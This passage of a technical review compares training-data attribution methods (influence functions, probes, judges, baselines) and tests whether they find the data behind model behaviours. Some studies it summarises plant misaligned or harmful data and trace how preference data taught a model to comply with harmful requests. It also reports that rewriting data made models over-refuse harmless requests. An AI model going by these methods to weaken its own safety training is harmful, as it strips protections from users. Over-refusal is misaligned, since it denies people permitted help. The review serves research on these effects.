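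In a test that did not depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee deleted every pair of asterisks that marked bold text in the training data. The retrained model used bold in just as many answers, so even a perfectly accurate attribution method could not have removed this behaviour by finding the documents with bold text.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems alone. All the behaviours except refusal appeared again, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. A model that gives both sides of political questions after training only on code cannot have learned this from political conversations in that training set. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned many of these behaviours as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant-like data brings that character out. An earlier training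 stage had included instructions and reasoning examples.

A calculation shows how this would produce a null result. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is $1-e^{-n/2000}$, where $n$ is the number of documents of any kind. With 25,000 documents it is over 99.99%, and after removing 25% of them it is still about 99.99%, because there are far more documents than are needed for the behaviour. Even with 2,500 documents left, it is 71%. Removing selected documents lowers the probability no more than removing the same number at random, because all documents contribute equally.

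An accurate influence function could also lead to a null result in this case. It would give every document a tiny score and correctly predict that removing 10% of them would change little. The ranking would still have a top 10% to remove. Comparing the size of the predicted change with the size of the change after retraining would show whether the method had failed or had correctly predicted no effect.

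Refusal, by contrast, did not increase at all when the model trained only on code. It returned when Rosser and Lee added back the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. The model therefore learned refusal from a limited set of documents, which both methods could find.

The result for validating feelings is harder to explain. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off the official assistant's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let the model from before fine-tuning continue them. That model already showed most of the behaviours, but validating feelings and refusal seemed to come from fine-tuning. Yet only refusal could be filtered out by removing documents. When they started from an earlier version of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text, removing documents reduced validating feelings somewhat more. Deleting only the 300 or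 so documents that contain the word "feeling" would be a simple test of whether the attribution methods had missed the cause.

With 100 test questions per behaviour, the experiment also could not detect small effects. For a behaviour that appears in about half of the answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a targeted removal could work 10 points better than a random one and the difference could still be mistaken for noise. The fine-tuned model was also much less reliable than a real assistant. It gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official model.

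### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

Some influence functions may fail because the query is too specific. If the query is the loss on one response about revenge that also mentions taxes and privacy law, documents about taxes may score highly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil" behaviour. If $v$ is this direction and $a(x,\theta)$ is the activation on a test input $x$, their score is

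$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x,\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

This is still an influence function, with the strength of the concept as the query. Their formula omits the usual minus sign.

They simplify the original score to get two others that take less compute, the projection difference and the vector filter. They first ignore the Hessian, then ignore how changes in the parameters affect different inputs differently. The resulting scores compare the concept direction with the way a training example pushes the activations. The projection difference estimates this push by subtracting the activation on the model's own response from the activation on the training response. The vector filter uses only the activation on the training response, so it is a probe. These steps link probes to influence functions, but they discard most of the information that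 makes the original score an estimate of the effect of retraining.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on several datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

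Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute also beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable for the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. On most datasets, the scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only about 0.37 to 0.45, so changing the query changed the ranking a lot even though both methods used EK-FAC.

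The main results compare the methods with each other and with training on all the data, but not with choosing examples at random. Removing the top examples could therefore have reduced the evil score partly by reducing the amount of training. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples is a more convincing test. It often produced a higher evil score than training on everything, and for insecure code Kowal and colleagues report an increase from about 1 to about 10. Less training would normally weaken the behaviour, so the methods must have concentrated the harmful examples, although a classifier for insecure code might have done the same.

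The missing control matters more in the test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter judged safest gave the same 67 and an evil score of 0.8, which is only 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. The evil score also rose with the amount of training data, so a random 5% might have scored low too. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing safe examples.

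The simple scores have a clearer advantage in speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, which also needs a separate calculation of the inverse Hessian.

### A harmful behaviour from preference training

Emergent misalignment datasets are artificial, but harmful behaviours also arise by accident. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports one case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family as OLMo 3, began to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. This stage trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that it prefers the accepted response over the rejected one.

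The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request also set a limit of 50 words. Before preference training, it refused both versions.

Goodfire's method compares two kinds of change in the model's activations:

1. For 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour, subtract the activations on the old model's refusal from those on the new model's harmful response, and average the differences. This gives a direction for the behaviour.
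2. For each training pair, subtract the activations on the rejected response from those on the accepted response.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the direction for the behaviour.

As a first causal check, Goodfire added this direction to the activations of the model as it was before preference training. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when the requests included an extra instruction. The direction therefore captured this specific behaviour rather than harmful compliance in general.

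The main check was to retrain without the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs of the 378,000 in the training set, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. In many of the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing the pairs, reduced the behaviour by 78% but gave slightly worse results on maths problems.

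The comparison included random removal, a language-model judge and a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs. The probe did best at the largest removal size, but the judge and LESS did better than the probe at the smallest. A paper that reported only one size could therefore have shown either the probe or the other two methods ahead. Once built, the probe cost about $30 in compute for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

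Goodfire obtained the largest reduction, 84%, by removing every pair with a response from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. This result isn't directly comparable with the 63%. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would delete about 37% of the pairs, while 30,000 pairs are only 8%. Four ways of ranking the data also identified four different sets of models, so the result doesn't show that one group was uniquely responsible.

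These successes are consistent with the OLMo 3 study. Goodfire removed training pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. This behaviour is closely related to refusal, the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out. Kowal and colleagues planted their harmful examples, much as Rosser and Lee did in their positive control. In all these cases, a recognisable group of examples taught something that most of the other data did not. Filtering seems to fail when the behaviour is part of an assistant's general character.

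### Rewriting influential examples

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues compared rewriting training examples with deleting them or giving them extra weight. They studied how often models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. They kept the order of the training data fixed so that it could not cause differences between runs.

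Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had only weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight further or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples produced no consistent pattern.

Rewriting kept each instruction but replaced its response with a stock sentence, which expressed uncertainty or a lack of information to encourage declining, or a readiness to comply to discourage it. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the rewriting that encouraged declining.

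| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the better of the two groups increased the rate by 10 to 16 percentage points more than rewriting random examples did, and the effect grew with the number of rewritten examples. Some of the gain came from models refusing too often. In OLMo2-7B, for example, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples reduced the share of refusals that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

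The choice of which examples to rewrite matters, as well as the rewriting itself. Using OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues compared examples chosen by EK-FAC with those chosen by TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient length, training loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples chosen by EK-FAC produced the largest lasting effects. The probe worked well for making the model decline to answer less often but was little use for making it decline more often, probably because many of the probe's top examples already declined to answer, so rewriting them changed little.

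Why would the same examples respond to rewriting but not to deletion? The influence formula suggests part of the answer. Deleting example $z$ should change the query by $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$, while replacing it with a rewritten version $\tilde z$ should change it by

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_f(\tilde z)-\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{n}.$$

If the original example has an influence of −2 and the rewritten one has an influence of 10, deletion raises the value measured on the query by $2/n$ and rewriting raises it by $12/n$. Rewriting can therefore produce a detectable effect when the effect of deletion is too small to distinguish from noise. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores for the rewritten responses, the scores of the examples that had discouraged the behaviour changed sign.

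But they selected examples by $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$ alone, which does not predict how much a new response would change the model. Selecting by the absolute size of the score, ignoring its sign, worked about as well. The scores therefore seem to find examples closely connected to the behaviour, and their advantage does not depend on predicting the right direction. When Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples still usually had much more effect than rewriting random ones. This suggests that much of the useful information in the ranking is about the instructions rather than one particular model.

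A language-model judge could therefore be a strong competitor. It could look for training examples that contain an answer to an unanswerable question, which are natural targets for rewriting. Luo and colleagues did not include such a judge, but one was the best method in Rosser and Lee's positive control.

The results for refusing harmful requests were similar but less uniform. Before any change, OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.42, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63. On another such test, taken from WildJailbreak, the two selections led to almost the same score, 0.33 and 0.35. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

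These experiments support a version of the utility claim. A developer who wants to change how a model responds to a certain kind of request can use influence scores to choose which responses to rewrite, and influence scores work better for this than several scores that take less compute. The experiments do not support the counterfactual claim, because the formula's predictions for deletion and changes in weight were unreliable. They also do not show that the selected examples caused the original behaviour, since rewriting an example can teach the model a new response even if that example did not teach it the old one.

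## Which models, datasets and queries have been covered

Studies have tested influence functions and related attribution methods on models ranging from logistic regression to language models with billions of parameters, but they cover this range unevenly. The table below describes fourteen of the main studies, two of which cover settings that the others mostly leave out. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tests whether the same training data affect models of very different sizes in the same way. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for its own responses.

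| Study | Model | Training stage | Training data | Queries | Retraining and seeds | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang (2017) | Logistic regression; convolutional network with 2,616 parameters | From scratch | 55,000 MNIST images, or a tenth of MNIST | One misclassified image per published plot | Single deletions; the network continued from one finished model | Training loss and random order, for label errors |
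| Basu and colleagues (2021) | Small networks to ResNet50 | From scratch | 150 flowers to 1.2 million images | Two test images per network in most of the larger tests | Single deletions, mostly continued from one finished model | A run with nothing deleted, on ImageNet |
| K and Søgaard (2021) | Small convolutional networks | From scratch | 800 to 1,000 images | 200 test images | Single deletions, averaged over up to 20 models | Gradient similarity |
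| Park and colleagues (2023) | ResNet-9, ResNet-18, BERT | From scratch; fine-tuning for BERT | Up to 1.2 million examples | 2,000 test examples | 100 random halves, five seeds each | Earlier influence functions, representation similarity, datamodels; BM25 for facts |
| Chang and colleagues (2024) | 8-billion-parameter language model | Pretraining | 160 billion tokens | Short factual answers | None; one extra training step per passage | BM25, annotated sentences |
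| Li and colleagues (2024) | Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b | LoRA | 40 to 250 examples in the harmful-data task | Harmful responses, class members, trigger phrases | Only on top-ranked examples | Grad-Dot, representation similarity |
| Jiao and colleagues (2025) | Language models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Pretraining and fine-tuning | 6,708 examples to a million documents | 8 to 100 examples per task; 285 facts; unsafe examples | After selection or removal; three draws for random selection | BM25, representation similarity, gradient similarity, classifiers |
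| Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) | Language models, 40 to 760 million parameters; ResNets up to a billion | From scratch | Ten text distributions; CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Six text test sets; held-out images | One language model per distribution and size; random subsets for images | Random selection |
| Vitel and Chhabra (2025) | RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning | Eight language datasets with added label noise | A validation set per dataset | After removing 30%; ten seeds | Gradient similarity, random removal |
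| Yu and colleagues (2026) | A 4-billion-parameter model; mT5-small | LoRA; fine-tuning | 50 to 2,500 documents on invented functions; FTRACE-TREX | 50 facts | mT5-small, three or eight seeds | BM25, representation similarity, Grad-Dot |
| Rosser and Lee (2026) | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoRA | About 25,000 documents | Seven behaviours, 100 questions each | After removing 10% or 25% | Random removal, probe, activation method, language-model judge |
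| Luo and colleagues (2026) | Four language models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 64,000 examples | 300 questions that a model should decline | After deletion, reweighting or rewriting, with a fixed data order | Random choice, TRAK, gradient similarity, loss, probe |
| Sindlinger and colleagues (2026) | GPT-2 small and medium | Pretraining | 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens | 100 to 1,000 sentence pairs for each of four constructions; facts | Without the target property, one seed | BM25, gradient similarity |
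| Nautiyal (2026) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning after a supervised warm-up | 1,000 training steps | One planted behaviour, 20 prompts | Three seeds, in a closely matched earlier setup | Gradient size, fluency, random choice |

Early studies mostly used image classifiers trained from scratch, usually on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most recent studies fine-tune language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their queries concern a short answer or one recognisable behaviour. There is much less evidence about pretraining, long answers and reinforcement learning.

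### Fine-tuning and pretraining

No study in the table repeatedly retrained a large language model from scratch, and Grosse and colleagues did not repeat their models' pretraining either.

Sindlinger and colleagues came closest to testing the counterfactual claim, by pretraining GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. Removing those sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, from 86% to 54%, so the sentences mattered as a group. But nobody retrained without the sentences that the attribution methods ranked highest, so the experiment does not test the claim itself.

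Tests of influence functions on LoRA fine-tuning, whether the results are good or bad, are weak evidence about pretraining, where each document is one among billions. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical LoRA setting trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. In these tests, influence functions can rank only the fine-tuning examples, so they cannot find a pretraining document that taught the model a fact. Each example also has far more weight than a pretraining document does, since the training set can be as small as the 40 examples in Li and colleagues' smallest harmful-data test.

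### The choice of queries

Results vary between queries, so testing only a few hand-picked ones can make influence functions look excellent or poor. Sindlinger and colleagues measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the target property. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best method reached 86% for "there are" sentences with words such as "few", but 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it reached 35% in that model and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia.

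K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four constructions, while TrackStar did best on facts. For reflexives, the methods also needed a contrast between a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") and an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"), a pair that someone investigating a real model's answer usually doesn't have.

The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution only on the 261 that were lost when the sentences mentioning the relevant names together were removed. This choice is sensible because only those facts have a confirmed source, but the results may not apply to facts that a model can learn from indirect evidence.

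*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the scores of 12 methods on five tasks and seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. Agreement between different types of method, such as gradients and keyword matching, was low and depended heavily on the task, but the pattern was stable across model families and sizes. Testing new tasks may therefore matter more than testing new models. The comparison does not show which method is right.

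### Long answers

Most queries concern a single word, a short phrase or the rate of a behaviour. Longer answers are harder to test because a model can express the same content in many ways. Suppose retraining lowers the probability of every token in an answer from 0.90 to 0.88. A one-token answer becomes slightly less likely, but the probability of one exact 200-token answer falls by 99%. The model might still give the same answer in other words, so a test based on that exact text would exaggerate the change.

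*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning on long solutions. It calculates scores for whole examples, passages within them and single tokens such as "wait". The passage and token scores give more detail about which parts of a solution matter, but testing them would require retraining without the passages or tokens they identify.

### Training order

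An influence function computed from the final model gives two identical documents the same score, even if the model read one at the start of training and the other at the end. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead estimate the effect of removing a document from one particular step. If the model reads document $z$ at step $s$ and training ends at step $T$, the loss $f$ on a test example changes by approximately

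$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the examples used at step $k$. The product describes how later training changes the document's effect. If the step size times the curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each later step keeps 99% of the effect in that direction. After 100 steps 37% is left, and after 1,000 steps almost nothing.

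In a 410-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues estimated that the influence of training data was high briefly at the start, low for most of training and high again near the end. Choosing better training batches during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout. Early data can therefore matter a great deal, and a score from the last checkpoint cannot separate the effect of a document's content from the effect of when it appeared in training.

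### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, called rollouts, so the training set is not fixed. Removing one rollout changes the model and therefore the rollouts it generates later.

Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, first studied attribution in this setting, using gradient similarity within a single round of training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tracked influence across rounds. On two simulated control tasks, they removed subsets of the data, retrained, and let the changed models collect new data. Their method had linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Accounting for the change in later data made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, and a full training run has many more in which this effect could build up.

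Nautiyal rewarded a language model for answering the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In the earlier setup, the rewarded rollouts were known to cause this answer, because retraining without them made it 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

Attribution methods seemed to find the training steps that contained these rollouts, with over four times the precision of chance. But ranking steps by gradient size, without any query, did as well or better on two of three seeds. No method did meaningfully better than chance among the steps in which the model had received the extra rewards and learned from them.

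Scores for individual rollouts were also unstable. With one trained model, a measure for which 0.5 is chance fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when Nautiyal generated a new set of responses, so a single run could have supported either a favourable or an unfavourable conclusion. The gradient of the trigger word alone matched the behaviour on all three seeds, so the rest of the response may have obscured the signal. These results cover one planted behaviour and come from gradient similarity and a simplified version of TRAK, so they are only indirect evidence about influence functions.

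### Do small models predict large ones?

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of text, then compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker for 40-million-parameter models on two question-answering tests.

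This is good evidence that changing a whole data source has similar effects on models within this range, but weaker evidence about changing single documents, which alters the training data far less. Ten selections also leave considerable uncertainty. A measured correlation of 0.90, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. The largest of these language models was also less than a tenth the size of Chang and colleagues' model.

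For single examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from small image models, called proxies, to predict how retraining would affect a large model. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is low, and they acknowledge that more accurate methods might depend more on model size.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests which proxies work when the target model is unavailable. The table shows TRAK's linear datamodeling scores for a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 images, based on retraining on 50 subsets.

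| Proxy | Size relative to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and size | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Very small ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size. The paper recommends choosing a proxy from the target's architecture family, but this is not enough, since the ResNet-18 is in that family and still did worst of these five. For a six-layer music model, a three-layer proxy scored 0.45 and a nine-layer one 0.29. Training proxies to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. Someone who can only query a commercial model and doesn't know its design therefore has little basis for choosing a proxy.

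In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) made proxies by compressing the target model, then used them to select fine-tuning data for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Data selected with ready-made smaller models led to worse benchmark results than data selected with the target in all four model families, by 0.9 to 2.2 points on average. Data selected with the largest compressed proxies led to better results than the target's in three of the four. A proxy that copied the target's influence scores perfectly would only match the target's results, so these benchmarks do not measure how well influence carries over from proxy to target. The main comparisons also omit random selection, so they do not show how much any of the influence scores helped.

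Methods may rank differently at larger scales, even if one method's scores carry over. *Influcoder* (2026) cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which activation-based selection could outperform influence-based selection at larger scales.

### Which layers to use

Storing gradients for a whole language model takes a lot of memory, so many studies use only some of its layers. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues concluded that the first layer, which turns words into vectors called embeddings, is the most useful. They argued that gradients in other layers cancel out more. If one training example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, the weight does not move, but both examples can still get large scores from that weight.

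Vitel and Chhabra reached a different conclusion with newer and larger models. Gradients did cancel least in the embeddings. In Mistral 7B, the average ratio of the individual gradients' total size to the change in the weights was 3.5 for the embeddings and about 16 to 21 elsewhere. Yet scores from the middle attention layers were better than embedding scores for deciding which noisy examples to remove before retraining. Combining the layers' scores by rank or vote also often worked better than averaging them.

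The earlier study used one influence method and smaller models. Several things changed between the two studies, so we can't tell from the comparison which change reversed the result. Researchers should therefore test the choice of layers for each model and task. A poor result from the last layer alone, like the one Epifano and colleagues got on larger problems, may not apply to the rest of the network.

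### The defence of small settings

The two main arguments for small-scale tests are that retraining is feasible only at that scale, and that a method that fails there, where its assumptions nearly hold, is unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

The argument that retraining takes too much compute is strong for pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing their experiments with only one seed would take about 730 GPU-hours. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so one pass through Chang and colleagues' corpus with their 8-billion-parameter model would take about 660 times as much compute as the largest GPT-2 run. A linear datamodeling score based on 500 such models would take about 330,000 times as much compute as that GPT-2 run.

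The compute needed for retraining is no longer a good reason to test a method only on small image classifiers if it is meant for fine-tuned language models. Luo and colleagues and the OLMo 3 study both retrained 7-billion-parameter models after changing the data, and Vitel and Chhabra used ten seeds with models of up to that size.

Logistic regression has a single minimum, as influence functions assume, so there would be little reason to expect a method that failed there to work in a neural network. But a small network does not necessarily satisfy every assumption better than a large one. For example, Koh and Liang's small network had not converged, and training noise was a bigger problem for Vary and colleagues' ResNet-9 than for their fine-tuned BERT.

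Influence functions assume a tiny change to the training data, which holds better for large datasets because one example is a smaller share of the data. A method could therefore fail on a small dataset because of an error that would be negligible on a large one.

Direct evidence on scale gives the argument some support. When Sindlinger and colleagues increased the training data from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and used a larger model for the biggest datasets, the share of relevant sentences among the top ten fell for reflexives and changed only modestly for the other constructions.

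The argument also applies only to failures. Influence functions that worked well in logistic regression often did not work well in deeper networks, so a good result in a small setting has to be repeated in the setting where people plan to use the method.

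## What a strong baseline consists of

An influence function uses the trained model, its gradients and its Hessian. A baseline that leaves out one of these shows what that part contributes. For example, if Grad-Dot, which omits the Hessian, does as well as an influence function, the Hessian has not helped on that test.

| Baseline | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | The same change made to an equal number of random examples | Does the ranking matter? |
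| Model-free method | BM25, or similarity according to an outside embedding model | Does the trained model matter? |
| Representation similarity or a probe | A comparison of the trained model's activations | Do gradients matter? |
| Gradient similarity | Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos | Does the Hessian matter? |
| Judge or classifier | A language model that rates each example, or a classifier built for the task | Is attribution needed? |
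| Oracle | The examples known to be correct, or effects measured directly | How much could be gained? |

An embedding model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. It is an outside model if it is separate from the model being studied.

The minimum baseline is an equal number of randomly chosen documents. A ranking can beat it just by finding documents on the right topic, so a stricter baseline draws random documents from the same topic. *Capabilibara*, a study of which training documents support a language model's abilities, compared making models unlearn the 200 highest-ranked documents in each topic with making them unlearn five times as many random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, unlearning the ranked documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning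 the random ones. On the other benchmarks, the advantage was weaker, absent or reversed.

An oracle shows whether a test can distinguish good rankings from bad ones. If removing the known cause of a behaviour has no more effect than removing random examples, a method that finds that cause will score no better than random selection. But an oracle built from correct relevance labels does not always identify causes. In Yu and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment, removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy more than removing every document annotated as relevant.

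### An early warning from language tasks

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, asked whether simple similarity could replace influence functions. They fine-tuned BERT on SST, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test examples, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the model's original prediction. The table shows the average change for some of the methods. A larger drop suggests the method found more important examples.

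| Examples removed | SST, 50 | SST, 500 | MNLI, 50 | MNLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Representation similarity, distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Representation similarity, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Grad-Dot | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Grad-Cos | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
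| Influence function, normalised | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |

Over 50 repetitions, the results of random removal had a standard deviation of about 0.02. On MNLI with 50 examples removed, the influence function was therefore no better than chance, while both forms of similarity were clearly better. With 500 removed, the influence function beat similarity on MNLI, but Grad-Dot did better still, so using gradients helped in that case but using the Hessian did not.

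Another experiment used an outside embedding model as a baseline. A model trained on MNLI may decide that one sentence follows from another only because they share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test examples where the model had made this mistake and measured the word overlap between the two sentences in the top-ranked training example. The overlap averaged 0.56 when examples were ranked by cosine similarity of the trained model's own activations. It averaged 0.38 with the outside embedding model and 0.40 for random examples, so the higher overlap depended on using the trained model.

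In the same experiment, the influence function and Grad-Dot both scored 0.43, and their normalised versions both scored 0.55. Dividing by gradient length therefore raised the score by 0.12, and using the Hessian did not change it. Comparing only an ordinary influence function with Grad-Cos would not have separated these two effects. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of grammar and facts by normalising the gradients in all three influence methods, so that the methods differ mainly in how they treat curvature.

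The 2021 results are a reason for caution about computationally heavy methods, but they don't settle how good those methods are in general. The removal test computed influence functions using only BERT's last layer, because the full calculation was infeasible. Even a version with the top five layers took about five minutes per test example on a GPU from 2015. Scoring all 1,821 SST test sentences would have taken six days, compared with 0.2 seconds for similarity.

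### Pixels and outside embeddings for image generators

Keyword search cannot compare images, so studies of image generators use other model-free baselines. The crudest is pixel similarity, which compares two images' colour values position by position. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and describes CLIP similarity as independent of the image generator. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds CLIP's text features, as well as fine-tuned-for-attribution versions of CLIP and DINO, another image model.

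*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared such baselines with gradient methods on diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps. The paper's own method, DAS, estimates how removing a training image would change the noise the model predicts at each step. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for generated images as percentages, where 100 is a perfect ranking. The gradient methods averaged their calculations over 10 or 100 noise steps.

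| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ArtBench-2 artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| CLIP similarity | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Grad-Cos, 10 steps | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Grad-Cos, 100 steps | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| TRAK, 10 steps | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| TRAK, 100 steps | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| DAS, 10 steps | 15.2 | 30.8 |
| DAS, 100 steps | 23.7 | 32.3 |

With 10 steps, TRAK did no better than the best similarity baseline on either dataset. From those results alone, one could have concluded that TRAK adds nothing to a comparison of pixels. With 100 steps, TRAK scored more than twice as high as the best baseline on the artworks and about four times as high on the photographs. Grad-Cos scored below pixel similarity on the photographs even with 100 steps, so TRAK's curvature correction probably accounts for much of its lead.

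Similarity can also perform better on one measure than on another. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes images to whole groups of training images, includes a baseline that scores each group by its average CLIP similarity to the generated image. This baseline was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups overall, but usually weaker at identifying the most important one.

A proposed method may contain a baseline as one of its parts. To save compute, Lin and colleagues tested a version of DAS that first uses CLIP to select the 1,000 most similar training images and gives all the others a score of zero. The baselines for such a method should include CLIP similarity alone, since the filter may account for much of the method's performance.

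### The minimum set for each test

Few tests need every baseline. The sets below are a synthesis of the evidence so far rather than a published standard.

| Test | Random control | Model-free method | Activations | Gradients | Judge or classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without one example | Retraining with nothing deleted | BM25 or outside embedding | Representation similarity | Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos | Not needed | Deletion effects averaged over separate runs |
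| Random subsets | Not needed, as random scores average zero | BM25 or outside embedding | Representation similarity | Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos | Not needed | A datamodel, or the highest score that training noise allows |
| Fact tracing | Recall expected by chance | BM25 and outside embedding | Representation similarity | Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos | A judge that reads the top search results | Annotated documents |
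| Mislabelled examples | Random order | Not needed | Not needed | Gradient length | Held-out loss | Known wrong labels |
| Unsafe examples | Precision expected by chance | BM25 | Representation similarity and a probe | Grad-Cos | Safety classifier | Known unsafe examples |
| Selecting training data | Several random selections | BM25 | Representation similarity | Grad-Cos | Quality classifier | Measured effect of training on each document |
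| Removing or rewriting data | Several random choices of equal size | Keyword search | Probe | Grad-Cos | Language-model judge | A known cause, in a positive control |

For images, pixel and CLIP similarity take the place of BM25.

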